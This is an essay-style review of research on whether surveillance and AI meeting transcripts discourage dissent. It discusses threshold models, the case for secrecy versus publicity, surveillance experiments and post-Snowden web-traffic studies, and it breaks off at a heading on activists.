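A recorder that makes only one person slightly more cautious can silence a whole group. Suppose five people doubt a plan. The first will object unprompted, the second after hearing one objection, the third after two, and so on. All five end up objecting. Now suppose that AI logging makes the first person wait for one other objection and changes nobody else. Everyone is then waiting for someone else to object, so nobody speaks, even though the average number of objections a doubter needs to hear has risen only from 2 to 2.2.

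The example adapts a model by the sociologist Mark Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*. A person's threshold is the number or share of others who must act before that person will. If r(t) is the share of the group that has acted by time t, and F(x) is the share with thresholds of x or less, then

r(t + 1) = F[r(t)]

and the process stops when r no longer changes. Granovetter imagined a crowd of 100 people with thresholds from 0 to 99, in which one broken window leads to a riot of 100. If the person with a threshold of 1 has a threshold of 2 instead, the riot ends with one rioter. Newspapers would describe a crowd of radicals in the first case and a lone troublemaker in the second, though the two crowds are almost identical.

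With five doubters, the damage depends entirely on who becomes more cautious.

| Thresholds | Doubters who speak |
|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 (no logging) | 5 |
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 5 | 4 |
| 0, 1, 2, 4, 4 | 3 |
| 0, 1, 3, 3, 4 | 2 |
| 0, 2, 2, 3, 4 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0 |

In every row below the top one, logging has raised one person's threshold by one. A survey of average comfort would show the same tiny change each time. In the model, a silent meeting is also hard to interpret, because everyone may have agreed or five people may have been waiting for each other.

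The economist Timur Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, explains why outsiders, and even the group itself, may not notice discontent. People who dislike their government hide it while the opposition looks weak, which Kuran calls preference falsification. Hiding their views also makes people feel they are betraying themselves. *Streets and Crowds in (Post-) Communist Romania* explains that people join the opposition once the external penalties for joining are easier to bear than this sense of self-betrayal. A slight increase in visible opposition can then lead many others to join. Kuran applied the theory to Eastern Europe in *Now out of Never*, arguing that people who hid their dislike of communist governments misled everyone, including themselves, about how likely a successful uprising was.

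A transcript of a silent meeting could mislead the five doubters in the same way. But Kuran's theory is easier to apply after a revolution than before one, because nobody can directly observe people's hidden preferences.

The example works only if nobody is willing to object first. If a sixth doubter with a threshold of 0 joins the silenced group, all six speak. A blunt colleague or an outside adviser with nothing to lose may therefore prevent most of the silencing. A manager who asks each person directly might do the same, since nobody then has to go first unprompted.

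Someone can also start a cascade by chance. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* (Macy and Evtushenko, 2020) simulates people who occasionally act before reaching their threshold or fail to act after reaching it. In groups of 1,000, this small amount of randomness started a cascade that quickly reached everyone, but in groups of 10 the outcome remained unpredictable. Applying the paper's main formula to the five silenced doubters gives a chance of just under 4% that someone speaks in any one round, or about 31% over ten rounds, which may be more rounds than a short meeting allows.

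Private conversation can also help dissent start, because two doubters who find each other in a side chat no longer have to wait for someone else to object first. Swaab, Phillips and Schaerer (2016), in *Secret conversation opportunities facilitate minority influence in virtual groups*, found that the chance to talk secretly helps minorities influence online groups. A system that also logs private messages could discourage doubters from using side chats this way.

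In the same model, a record can instead encourage dissent. If one nervous person expects to get credit for objecting because there is a record, that person's threshold may fall from 1 to 0, and all five will speak. A doubter could also search the log and find that people in earlier meetings raised the same objection.

### The case for keeping a record

People who know that others will read their reasons may choose better ones. The political theorist Jon Elster calls this the "civilizing force of hypocrisy", and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy opens its discussion of public deliberation with it. A speaker in front of an audience can rarely say "this is good for me" and has to offer a reason that appeals to everyone. The speaker then has to apply the same principle even when it is inconvenient. The principle also can't match the speaker's interests too closely, or listeners will recognize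 it as self-serving, so the speaker has to concede something.

On Thursday, a manager whose bonus depends on the quarter would probably say on the record that customers need better fraud protection over the holiday. The engineer could then use that reason to argue against the release, because a filter nobody can switch off might block customers' genuine payments. The decision could improve even if the manager's motives stayed the same. But this depends on who reads the record. If the only reader is a boss who also wants a good quarter, the manager can openly argue that the release would help the quarter's results.

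A record also helps outsiders hold a group to account. Without one, customers or shareholders can judge only the result. Suppose two companies release filters that fail. One team discussed the risk and had a sensible answer, while the other ignored the only person who raised it. The results look identical, so outsiders need a record of each team's reasons to tell which team judged badly and which was unlucky.

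Dissenters may need proof that they objected. Under the Model Business Corporation Act, a template for company law in many US states, a director who attends a board meeting counts as having agreed to its decisions unless they take a formal step, such as having their dissent entered in the minutes. A record can therefore protect a director from liability for a decision they opposed.

However, a record that proves a dissenter right does not always protect them from their colleagues. In July 1985 Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at the rocket manufacturer Morton Thiokol, warned in a memo that faulty seals could cost lives on the space shuttle. After the Challenger disaster six months later, the memo helped investigators establish what the company had known. It vindicated Boisjoly, but colleagues shunned him for cooperating with the investigation.

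Boisjoly wrote the memo deliberately and chose who would receive it. A director who dissents in the minutes also chooses the words. An AI transcript preserves objections that people never meant to put on record, including clumsy ones. This helps a dissenter who did not think to write a memo, but it takes away the choice of whether to leave evidence.

### Closed doors, publicity and power

Elster also saw advantages in secrecy. In *Deliberation and Constitution Making* (1998), he compared the Philadelphia convention of 1787, which wrote the US constitution in secret, with the French assembly of 1789–91, which met in front of noisy public galleries. James Madison, a delegate at Philadelphia, later said that secrecy let members change their minds, because they would have felt bound to defend their first positions if they had announced them publicly. Secrecy also made it easier for members to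 bargain over their own interests.

In *Behind Closed Doors*, Simone Chambers (2004) explains the trade-off between private and public discussion by arguing that good reasons should survive careful questioning and be ones that the people affected could accept. Closed doors help with questioning because people can admit doubts and concede points without embarrassment, but insiders may settle for reasons that serve only themselves. In public, speakers have more incentive to appeal to the common good, but also to flatter the audience, oversimplify or protect their image. Chambers calls the resulting shallow appeals to the public good "plebiscitory" reason.

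Only some people can read an internal AI transcript, so it could combine the disadvantages of closed and public discussion. People in the meeting have reason to protect their image because the manager's boss can read it. They also don't have to find a reason that would satisfy the customers who bear the risk of a failed filter, since those customers have no access to the transcript.

Several writers see a place for both openness and secrecy. The political scientist Jane Mansbridge, whom IVN quotes, asks in which contexts the benefits of more transparency outweigh the drawbacks. *Secret Government* (2021) argues that legislators should deliberate behind closed doors, but only if outsiders have specific ways to hold them to account. Bruno (2017), in *Democracy Beyond Disclosure*, treats secrecy and transparency as complements, with qualified duties to disclose and qualified permissions to meet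 in private.

Mill's view of voting helps explain when publicity or secrecy is appropriate, because he thought the case for publicity depended on what the people watching could do to the voter. Although he worried about social pressure, he opposed the secret ballot. In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), he argued that a vote is power over other people, so voters should answer for it publicly. But he accepted that secrecy had been justified a generation earlier, when landlords and employers could coerce voters.

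When a record is published also matters. Madison took detailed notes at the Constitutional Convention in Philadelphia, but they appeared in print only in 1840, after every delegate had died. By then nobody could punish the delegates for unpopular remarks, but voters could no longer hold them to account.

Supporters of records and supporters of closed doors could therefore agree that whether a record helps or harms open disagreement depends on who can read it, when, and what power they have over the speaker. If the manager's boss can search a transcript of the Thursday meeting before the next appraisal, the engineer has a reason to keep quiet. If only an independent reviewer can open it, and only after a release has failed, the engineer can still prove they objected, and the manager still has to give reasons that would look respectable to an outsider.

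## Experiments on surveillance and willingness to speak

Experiments on surveillance have mostly become gentler since White and Zimbardo threatened to send participants' tapes to the FBI. Researchers now usually remind some participants that companies or governments collect data about them, then ask everyone how willing they are to speak. In a few experiments, researchers instead put people in groups, vary who is watching, and measure what people decide or produce.

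### Six weeks of news about surveillance

Festic, Büchi and colleagues, in *Dataveillance inhibits legitimate communication* (2026), tested the dataveillance model on 827 internet users in German-speaking Switzerland, a sample that matched the online population by gender, age and education. In September and October 2023 they sent each person 19 prompts, one every three days, each with a notification and a short news article on a sensitive topic, such as online dating or health apps. Each time, every participant had a 70% chance of getting a version that mentioned surveillance, and otherwise got one that did not. Participants thought the study was about how people read news online.

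After reading, participants rated from 1 to 5 how comfortable they would feel sharing their opinion on the topic online. The researchers also asked them to search for sensitive information on the topic and paste in a link, unless they felt uncomfortable doing so. For some topics, the researchers also asked a personal question, such as whether participants had had a Covid vaccination, and let them answer that they did not feel comfortable saying online.

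The surveillance versions lowered comfort with sharing opinions by 0.17 points (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.21). That is about the drop that would result if one person in six gave a rating one point lower and everyone else's stayed the same. For comparison, women's ratings were 0.36 points lower than men's. The surveillance versions also cut the odds of searching by 13% (odds ratio 0.87) and the odds of disclosing personal information by 23% (odds ratio 0.77). If 80% of people would normally do each of these things, about 78% would search and 75% would disclose under the surveillance versions.

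Festic and colleagues estimate that the effect on opinion sharing varied from a drop of half a point for some participants to a rise of 0.17 for others. They suggest that the few who became more comfortable were showing reactance.

### One person over time, and one person against another

The 0.17 is a within-person effect. It compares each participant's answers after surveillance articles with the same participant's answers after ordinary ones, so consistent differences in boldness between people don't affect it. Festic and colleagues also looked for a between-person effect. Participants who happened to see more surveillance articles were, on average, less comfortable with searching than those who saw fewer. For sharing opinions and disclosing information, the difference was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

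Festic and colleagues conclude that chilling is mainly a reaction to the immediate situation. But the between-person comparison was a weak test, because most people happened to see similar numbers of surveillance articles. Nearly everyone who answered all 19 prompts would have seen between 9 and 17. If one person saw 10 and another saw 16, and each article lowered comfort by 0.17 points for that prompt only, their six-week averages would differ by 0.05 points (6/19 × 0.17), far less than the standard deviation of 0.82 in participants' usual levels of comfort.

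The estimated effect of seeing only surveillance articles rather than none was a fall of 0.42 points, with a confidence interval from a fall of about 0.93 to a rise of about 0.09. This range is consistent with no effect, a brief effect or one that builds up, so the experiment leaves open the suggestion by Büchi and colleagues that small chilling effects accumulate over the years.

Participants showed some sign of getting used to the situation. Over the six weeks, their comfort with sharing opinions rose by about 0.23 points regardless of which articles they saw, even though they also felt more watched. They may simply have grown familiar with the study, since their comfort with disclosing personal information fell over the same period.

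### Whether surveillance caused the drop

Participants were randomly assigned to versions, so something in the surveillance versions must have lowered comfort, but it is less clear that the thought of surveillance did. To check, the researchers asked participants how much they agreed with statements such as "My every move is watched online". The surveillance versions raised agreement by only 0.04 points on a five-point scale. If a stronger sense of being watched explained the whole effect, each one-point increase in that sense would have to lower comfort by more than four points, which is impossible on a scale from 1 to 5.

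One explanation is that the scale measured how strongly participants believed they were being tracked, rather than how much it was on their minds. They averaged 3.69 even after ordinary articles, so most already believed it. An article could bring that belief to mind without making it stronger. If so, a recording notice could also make people more careful in a meeting without telling them anything new. However, in a pretest with 2,974 people, the news articles raised people's sense of being watched, but the notification alone made no significant difference.

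Another explanation is that the paired articles differed in more than surveillance. On one day, the ordinary article covered a new abortion ban in some US states, while the surveillance article described women deleting period-tracking apps in case their data was used in connection with the ban. After reading the surveillance article, people may imagine discussing their own bodies rather than giving a political opinion, as they might after the ordinary one. The surveillance article also describes a specific danger, which could make people uneasy for reasons unrelated to who is watching them.

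This problem probably affects some topics more than others, because in some cases Festic and colleagues made the surveillance version by adding the theme to an existing article. No single topic significantly predicted the answers, so it is unlikely that one unusual pair of articles produced the result, but surveillance articles could still have been more alarming in general. Two topics, online grooming and household electricity use, did not raise participants' sense of being watched, and the researchers excluded them from the main results.

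Participants rated how comfortable they felt sharing an opinion, but did not have to post one. The other two measures, whether participants pasted a link and whether they answered a personal question, were closer to behaviour. In focus groups with 33 participants the following spring, most recognised their own results. Those who disagreed thought they held back more in daily life than in the study, because they trusted the university running it. If they judged themselves correctly, the real effect may be larger. The researchers also recorded and automatically transcribed the focus groups, with no unrecorded groups for comparison.

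### Other reminders that someone is watching

Elizabeth Stoycheff's *Under Surveillance* (2016) tested whether people hide minority opinions in particular. Stoycheff reminded a random subset of participants about US government surveillance, then showed everyone a made-up news item about American airstrikes on Islamic State in Iraq. Participants said what they thought most Americans believed and whether they would voice their own view publicly. Social Science Space's *Measuring the Damage Surveillance Does to Democracy* (2016), which describes the design, reports 224 participants, while Elektor's *Online Surveillance Has Chilling Effect, Study Finds* reports 255.

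In this experiment, people who thought they had nothing to hide held back the most. The effect almost disappeared among opponents of surveillance. Elektor reports that supporters of surveillance also spoke up more when they thought the majority agreed with them. Penney's conformity theory, unlike fear of punishment, explains why people would become readier to repeat a popular opinion. Counting only how many people spoke could hide this shift towards majority views.

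The pattern is uncertain because the sample was small for such a detailed result. The 255 participants fall into six groups, based on whether they got the reminder and whether they supported, tolerated or opposed surveillance. That averages about 42 people per group, before separating those in the majority from those in the minority. Stoycheff also couldn't randomly assign people's opinions, so supporters and opponents of surveillance may have differed in other ways.

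A later experiment by Stoycheff (2023) helps answer the objection that surveillance messages have a chilling effect merely because they are unpleasant. In it, 540 Americans saw a website with either a privacy notice about cookies or a notice about content moderation. According to Festic and colleagues' review of the research, both notices provoked negative feelings, but only the privacy notice, which implied surveillance, had a chilling effect.

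Strycharz and Segijn, in *Ethical side-effect of dataveillance in advertising* (2024), tested whether the way companies collect data affects how people react. They combined a survey of 334 people with an online experiment on 536, in the United States and the Netherlands. Festic and colleagues report that people's reactions depended on how advertisers gathered the data and that chilling was more common among Americans. But chilling here meant changing one's use of media, which differs considerably from withholding an objection. *Development and validation of the chilling effects in media scale* (2026) found that surveillance by companies and by governments chills people in partly different ways. Surveillance by an employer may have different effects again, because an employer knows its staff by name and decides their pay.

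In *Is knowledge power?*, Stubenvoll and Binder (2024) found no chilling effect from teaching people about data collection and privacy. They taught some of their 500 participants, mostly female Austrian students, either facts about data collection or practical privacy skills, and used browser histories to check for changes in behaviour. Neither lesson had a significant effect on behaviour, and the group that learned the facts experienced less chilling over time.

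The result could mean that people who feel less comfortable still behave as before, which would be a serious problem for studies that only measure comfort. It could also mean that explaining data collection calms people, while a story about someone harmed by it worries them. If so, a company that wants staff to speak freely might do better to explain exactly how its notetaker works than to say little about it.

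*Digital Surveillance and Self-Censorship in Autocracies* (Karpa, 2026), the largest of these experiments, measured what people actually withheld. It surveyed 5,025 people in Kazakhstan, where the government monitors the internet and has jailed critics. Before answering the questions, some participants read that the government might be able to access information about their online activity, some read that encryption kept their answers confidential, and the rest read ordinary instructions.

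The surveillance reminder raised the share of people who refused to answer sensitive questions by 3.3 percentage points on average. It had no effect on a harmless question about long working hours, so it did not just make people uncooperative in general. Most of the increase came from a question about whether protesting for political change is justified, where refusals rose from 28.6% to 32.6%. In relative terms, the share defending protest fell by about 8% and the share opposing it by about 4%, so the reminder seems to have deterred critical answers more. Refusals rose by 6.1 points among people who followed foreign media, compared with 0.9 points among everyone else.

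The promise of encryption had no measurable effect. Karpa suggests that losing privacy may affect people more than gaining it, or that the promise was too similar to the ordinary instructions. *Sharing is Daring*, an experiment on consent, also raises the possibility that prominent privacy notices push people towards conformity. An employer's assurance that nobody will misuse a transcript might therefore do little for people who already feel watched, though most employers are less threatening than an authoritarian government.

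### Committees with an observer

The experiments above tested people individually, but *How Transparency Kills Information Aggregation* (Fehrler and Hughes, 2016) tested whether small committees made the right decision. In each of 20 rounds, 132 students in Zurich formed groups of two committee members and one observer. A computer chose a blue jar or a red jar with equal probability, and the members had to work out which. Each member had a 25% chance of being an expert, who knew the right colour. Otherwise the member was a novice, who received a hint that was right 55% of the time.

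Members first announced their hints, though they could lie or stay silent, then chatted for 90 seconds and voted. The committee chose red only if both members voted for it, and otherwise stayed with blue. Members were paid according to how likely the observer thought they were to be experts, and earned nothing for a correct decision. In some sessions the observer saw only the committee's decision. In others the observer also saw each member's vote, or the votes and the whole discussion.

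In secret, members have good reason to share what they know, because the observer has to judge them together. They should make mistakes only when both are novices, which happens 56% of the time (0.75²). Two novices working together guess wrong 45% of the time, so the expected error rate is 25% (0.56 × 0.45).

When the observer is watching, novices want to hide that they are novices. Experts never need to change their minds, so a member who does is revealed as a novice. Each member should therefore vote for the colour of their own hint, which is right 66% of the time (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.55). When red is correct, the committee errs 56% of the time, because it needs both members to be right, which happens only 44% of the time. When blue is correct, it errs only if both are wrong, which happens 11% of the time.

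The results were close to these predictions for secret and fully open committees.

| What the observer saw | Wrong decisions when blue was correct | Wrong decisions when red was correct | All wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision only | 28% | 26% | 27% |
| Decision and votes | 16% | 46% | 31% |
| Discussion, decision and votes | 16% | 51% | 33% |

Over 90% of members in secret committees said in the chat whether they were experts or novices, and almost all told the truth. In open committees, where the observer could read the chat, only half said which they were. Four-fifths of those claimed to be experts, and about half of these claims were false. Novices in secret committees always gave way when a partner who claimed to be an expert contradicted their hint, but novices in open committees did so less than half the time.

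Openness made members disagree more when they voted and made their decisions worse. It discouraged them from admitting ignorance and changing their minds, as Madison said publicity would have done at the Philadelphia convention. Someone who counted only the objections in these committees might have concluded that openness encouraged dissent. On Thursday, the person most affected might be a colleague who wants to ask whether the team can undo a release but keeps quiet to avoid looking ignorant.

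Publishing votes while keeping the discussion private worked less well than secrecy, although Fehrler and Hughes had predicted that it would work equally well. Some experts misled their partners, lying about their information 19% of the time and withholding it another 5%, apparently so that they would stand out when novices voted wrongly. A company that deletes its transcripts but keeps an AI summary of who took which side could give its staff a similar incentive.

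Openness did make committees less likely to choose red when blue was correct, because stubborn members rarely reached the unanimity that a change required. By the model's formulas, an outsider should prefer open committees if a wrongful change is more than about 2.2 times as harmful as a wrongful refusal to change. If releasing the fraud filter needed everyone's agreement, an open record might block more bad releases but would also block more good ones.

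The experiment gave members no stake in the decision, whereas engineers usually care whether their product works. This probably exaggerates the effect of reputation. Even without a stake, members in Zurich were more honest than the theory predicted, and some lost money by it. However, the observer had direct power over members' pay, so the experiment resembles a meeting that the boss can replay more closely than most surveillance studies do.

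### Human and AI observers

The Zurich experiment used only human observers, but *Algorithmic versus human surveillance leads to lower perceptions of autonomy* (Schlund and Zitek, 2024) compared human observers with AI. In one experiment, 157 students met on Zoom in small groups to think up themes for a theme park. Some groups were joined by a participant named "AI Technology Feed", actually an account the researchers had set up. The other groups met a research assistant who would check on them. After three minutes, the observer told every group that it wasn't producing enough ideas. Each student then worked alone for five minutes, listing attractions for the park.

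Students with the AI observer listed 6.1 ideas on average, compared with 8.4 for those with the human observer. When the researchers invited feedback, 31% of the AI group criticised the monitoring, compared with 7% of the human group. But the human observer had left the call and come back to speak, while the AI feed stayed throughout and sent its message in writing. A second experiment, with 117 people, removed these differences by keeping both observers in the call without video and having both send written messages. The AI group still listed fewer ideas (6.2 compared with 7.7) and criticised the monitoring more often (12% compared with none), but both gaps were smaller. The AI group also reported less autonomy (3.9 compared with 4.6 on a seven-point scale), which statistically accounted for the extra criticism but not for the smaller number of ideas.

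The experiments had no unobserved group, so they can't show whether the AI observer lowered productivity or the human observer raised it. Schlund and Zitek also didn't measure disagreement within the groups, since they counted individual students' ideas. The criticism was a kind of dissent, and the AI observer drew more of it, but students may have found it easier to be rude about software than about a research assistant they had just met.

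Raveendhran and Fast's *Humans judge, algorithms nudge* (2021) seems to contradict this. In its five experiments, people were more willing to accept tracking at work when only technology did it, because they expected less judgement. The purpose of the tracking may explain the apparent contradiction. Schlund and Zitek asked 814 people to imagine working in a call centre that analysed their calls. People felt less autonomy under an algorithm than under a human when the purpose was to evaluate them, but not when it was to help them improve.

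An AI notetaker combines monitoring by software with possible review by people, which neither team tested. Employees might therefore lose the reassurance that no human will judge them and still worry that the software will misinterpret them. The call centre results suggest that staff who accept a notetaker as an aid could welcome it much less once managers start using its transcripts in appraisals.

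### AI in group discussions

In the most recent experiments that add AI to group discussions, the AI contributes to the conversation. *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) compares ordinary group chats with chats in which an AI raises counterarguments, and with a version in which it also passes on members' messages so that dissenters don't have to object openly. *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (2025) tests an AI facilitator, and *Observe, Ask, Intervene* (2025) tries out agents that intervene in meetings. If members of these groups object more or less than usual, the reason may be what the AI says rather than being recorded. The ordinary chats are also recorded, since any group chat leaves a written record.

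*Designing AI-Supported Focus Groups* (2026) warns that subtle signs of oversight can reduce dissent, but it relies on earlier research and does not test the claim. No published experiment seems to have randomly assigned groups to meet with or without a silent AI recorder and then measured dissent.

Such an experiment could use the group's decision as its outcome, so researchers would not have to record the groups without a notetaker. In the hidden-profile experiment by Schulz-Hardt and colleagues, groups chose the best candidate 62% of the time when one member favoured that candidate from the start. If a notetaker made that member timid enough to lower the rate to 50%, researchers would need about 264 groups with the notetaker and 264 without, or nearly 1,600 people in groups of three, for an 80% chance of detecting the fall. The transcript would also need to be read by someone with some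 power over the participants, such as the observer who determined members' pay in Zurich.

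## Internet traffic, surveys and interviews under real surveillance

Experiments can show that a reminder of surveillance makes people more cautious, but participants know they are in a study and that little will happen to them afterwards. Researchers have therefore also examined what people did when they learned that a government really was watching. Some used web traffic, which records behaviour without relying on people to describe it. Others used surveys and interviews, which can cover speech but depend on what people remember and are willing to admit.

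### Wikipedia after the Snowden disclosures

In June 2013 the Guardian and the Washington Post began publishing secret documents from Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA). The documents showed that the agency was collecting phone records and, through a programme called PRISM, data from nine internet companies. The public learned that month of surveillance that was already under way, so the disclosures serve as a natural experiment on the effects of awareness.

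In *Chilling Effects* (2016), Penney examined whether the June 2013 disclosures of NSA surveillance discouraged people from reading about terrorism. He studied 48 English Wikipedia articles that matched terrorism keywords the US Department of Homeland Security uses to monitor social media, such as "dirty bomb" and "suicide attack". The articles had over 81 million views from January 2012 to August 2014. Their average monthly views fell 19%, from 2.78 million before the disclosures to 2.25 million afterwards.

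Averages can mislead if views were already rising or falling, so Penney fitted separate trend lines to the months before and after June 2013, a method known as interrupted time series analysis:

views = b₀ + b₁ × month + b₂ × after + b₃ × months since June 2013 + error

"After" is 0 before the disclosures and 1 from then on. b₁ is the monthly growth before the disclosures, b₂ is any sudden jump or drop when they happened, and b₃ is any change in growth afterwards. If readers were frightened at first but soon recovered, b₂ would be negative and b₃ positive. If their caution grew over time, both would be negative.

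Across all 48 articles, Penney found a sudden drop of 995,085 views, about a third of the total for May 2013, and no significant change in growth. The article on Hamas distorted these results because it had 1.2 million views in July 2014, during a war in Gaza, compared with about 72,000 in a typical month. Without that article, the sudden drop was 24%, and growth of 41,421 views a month turned into a decline of 26,092 a month.

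Penney later wrote in *We Are Living in a Chilling New Era* that the surveillance had chilled tens of millions of people, perhaps more. Wikipedia's figures count views, not people, and the model implies that the 47 articles lost roughly 18 million views over 15 months. The claim therefore holds only if people also avoided many other articles. By the time the book came out, Penney had served as an unpaid expert witness for the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, in its lawsuit against the NSA.

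### Other explanations for the drop

Overall views of English Wikipedia also fell by 15% in June 2013, probably for reasons other than fear of surveillance. Penney subtracted this decline from the drop in views of the terrorism articles and attributed the remaining drop, roughly 10 percentage points, to chilling. Penney also checked this by comparing the 30 articles that raise the most privacy concerns with articles on similar but less sensitive topics.

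| Wikipedia articles | Drop in June 2013 |
|---|---|
| 47 on terrorism (without Hamas) | 24% |
| The 30 most sensitive of these | 26% |
| 23 on domestic security | 19%, not statistically significant |
| 34 on infrastructure, such as bridges | 2%, not statistically significant |
| All of English Wikipedia | 15% |

The estimated chilling effect is 24 percentage points if the infrastructure articles show what would have happened anyway, but only 7 if the security articles do. After Penney corrected for similarity between neighbouring months, the drops were 25% for the sensitive articles and 7% for the security ones, a gap of 18 points. Penney treats the security articles as unaffected because their drop was not statistically significant. But a 19% drop with a wide margin of error is not evidence that they were unaffected, and the important test is whether the sensitive and security articles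 differ.

The choice of articles raises another doubt. Penney asked 415 internet users how likely they would be to avoid each topic if they knew the government was monitoring people online. The average answer was 2.62 on a scale from 1 (very unlikely) to 5 (very likely), slightly towards unlikely. If fear caused the drop, the most sensitive articles should also have lost a much larger share of their views than the rest. They lost 26%, and subtraction gives a similar drop of roughly 23% for the other 17 articles, though the ratings may be too crude to separate the two groups.

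News can also move traffic more than surveillance does, as the Hamas article shows. In April 2013, two months before the disclosures, bombers attacked the Boston Marathon. If the attack led unusually many people to read articles on terrorism that spring, part of the drop in June was a return to normal.

The long decline after June is less certain than the sudden drop, since it appears only when the Hamas article is left out and is based on 15 months of data. The Signpost's *The chilling effect of surveillance on Wikipedia readers* (2017) adds that Penney counted only desktop views, at a time when readers were gradually moving to phones. That shift could explain the long decline but not the sudden drop. Penney's figures for Wikipedia as a whole cover all platforms, so they would not show the same decline.

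### Google searches

Marthews and Tucker (2014), in *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*, had already compared Google searches before and after the disclosures of June 2013. They studied 282 search terms in eleven countries and had people rate how sensitive each term was. Penney reports that they found a 5% fall in searches for certain sensitive terms. The press exaggerated this result. StatsChat's *Who's afraid of the NSA?* (2014), written by statisticians, responds to a report that Americans had stopped searching for forbidden words, and describes the real change as small but definite, and limited to the United States. Marthews and Tucker published a version covering 41 countries in 2017.

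Marthews and Tucker's data came from Google Trends, which gives each term's share of all searches, not the number of searches, and rescales it from 0 to 100. A term's share can fall even if people search for it as often as before. If total searches grow by 5% and searches for "dirty bomb" stay the same, its share falls by 4.8%. They also looked at popular, harmless terms, which helps only if those terms would otherwise have followed the same trend as the sensitive ones.

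Penney points out that the 2014 data stopped in mid-December 2013, so they cannot show whether the change lasted. People may also have moved their sensitive searches to another search engine. That would still be a reaction to surveillance, but they would not have lost access to any information. Penney also describes research on Microsoft's search engine, Bing, which found that people's privacy behaviour changed immediately after the disclosures but that the changes "faded quickly".

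Despite these problems, Wikipedia and Google traffic both moved in the direction expected if surveillance had a chilling effect, and neither measure relies on people to report their own motives. Most likely, some people became more careful, but by less than the headline drop of 30% suggests.

Both studies measured reading, however, which does not require contradicting anyone. Skipping an encyclopedia article has little consequence, whereas the engineer in the Thursday meeting would let a risky release go ahead by staying silent, so people might give up reading more readily than a serious objection. On the other hand, people may feel anonymous when they read alone, while anyone who objects in a recorded meeting does so in front of colleagues and under their own name. Someone who avoids reading about a risk also has less to say about it later. Page views cannot show whether any of this happened.

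### Two laws that had little effect on speech

Research that looks more directly at speech has found less chilling. Germany's Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG), which took full effect in 2018, exposed large social networks to heavy fines if they failed to remove illegal posts quickly. Critics predicted that both companies and users would become too cautious, but Maaß and colleagues (2024) found little self-censorship. The law put pressure on companies, however, and a user whose post disappeared usually lost only the post. In the decision-theory account of chilling, such a small loss gives people little reason to stay silent, but an employee whose words are kept in a permanent transcript could lose more.

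In Hong Kong, where people have much more to fear, Mak and colleagues (2024) questioned the same people more than once. They found that fear of the law had no direct effect on how much people expressed themselves on social media. Those who were more afraid did more to manage their privacy and also engaged more.

One explanation is that people who control their audience feel safe enough to keep talking. Someone worried about a post can limit it to friends or use another account, but an employee in a recorded meeting has no such control. If privacy controls kept people talking in Hong Kong, similar fear could silence more people at work.

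However, politically active people may have more to fear and more reason to protect themselves, so fear and engagement could rise together without either causing the other. A count of posts would also miss a change in what people wrote, so someone who replaced criticism of the government with comments on restaurants could look just as engaged as before.

### What people say they hold back

Surveys, including the Swiss one by Büchi, Festic and Latzer described earlier, suggest far more self-censorship than web traffic does. PEN America, an organisation that defends writers' freedom of expression, surveyed more than 500 American writers in the autumn after the Snowden disclosures. It reported that 16% had avoided writing or speaking on a topic because of surveillance, and 28% had cut back on or avoided social media. Writers who were angry about surveillance were probably the most likely to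 reply, so these figures are not a reliable estimate for writers in general.

For *Social Media and the "Spiral of Silence"* (2014), the Pew Research Center asked Americans where they would discuss the Snowden story. Of those surveyed, 86% were willing to discuss it in person, but only 42% of Facebook and Twitter users were willing to post about it. People who thought their co-workers agreed with them were about three times as likely to say they would join a conversation about it at work, as spiral of silence theory would predict. Posts last longer than conversations but also reach more people, so the gap does not show how much permanence matters. This makes the result hard to apply to recorded meetings, which are permanent like posts but have a small audience like conversations.

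*Internet surveillance, regulation, and chilling effects online* (Penney, 2017) compared several threats. In March 2014, 1,212 American internet users read short scenarios and said how each would affect them.

| Scenario | Less likely to speak or write about certain topics online |
|---|---|
| The user personally receives a legal threat over something they did online | 75% (40% much less likely) |
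| The government monitors people online | 62% (22% much less likely) |
| A vague new law bans online harassment | 39% |

The order of the scenarios is more informative than the percentages, because the same people answered about every scenario and anyone who exaggerates their own caution probably did so throughout. A threat addressed to them personally worried them more than general monitoring did. Penney also found that people expected to be more careful after someone in their social network received a legal threat. At work, seeing a colleague's recorded remark turn up in an appraisal might therefore silence a team more than months of routine recording.

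Women and younger people were more likely to expect a chilling effect and less likely to say they would defend themselves. But Penney found signs that the law against harassment might make women more willing to share things online. This fits Norton's argument that people speak more freely when they are less afraid of other speakers.

### Why self-reports are weak evidence

People can report self-censorship accurately only if they remember what they did not say, know why they did not say it, and are willing to tell a researcher. Someone who hesitates for two seconds and then drops a point may have forgotten it by evening. Others conform without noticing, as Kaminski and Witnov concluded. A survey would understate the effect in both cases.

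Fear can also stop people from answering surveys honestly. Pacific Standard's *The Chilling Effect Is Real* describes a telephone survey in which 77.2% of Muslim Americans said they knew no other Muslims who had changed their online behaviour to avoid government scrutiny. Few may have changed, but the magazine suggests that people may also be unwilling to criticise security measures to a stranger on the phone. Karpa's experiment in Kazakhstan found that a reminder of surveillance made people refuse sensitive questions. Surveys may therefore undercount the people who are most afraid.

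Other errors inflate the figures. Someone who was too busy or too shy to post may prefer to blame surveillance, and people who oppose surveillance can use a survey to protest against it. Question wording also matters. *We Are Living in a Chilling New Era* reports a 2018 survey of more than 2,200 American social media users, taken after the news that Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, had harvested the Facebook data of more than 87 million people. Some 82% said that they censored themselves on social media because of privacy concerns, but only 25% said that the scandal had led them to censor their Facebook posts. A company would similarly get a much higher figure by asking staff whether they were ever careful in recorded meetings than by asking whether the notetaker had changed what they said.

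Penney asked people to predict how they would respond to hypothetical scenarios, which avoids the problem of memory, but people also predict their own behaviour badly. Penney's respondents did not have to give up anything they wanted to say, whereas the writers who told PEN that they had avoided a topic were at least describing something they believed they had done.

Surveys can show high percentages while traffic changes only slightly, and both can be right. If 62% of people cut an activity by 8% and nobody else changes, the total falls by about 5%. Survey respondents who say they are "less likely to speak" could mean that they would make one fewer remark a year or that they would stop speaking completely. A useful follow-up in a workplace would be to ask people what they left out the last time they held back, and whether anyone else in the meeting made the same point.

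### Activists under surveillance

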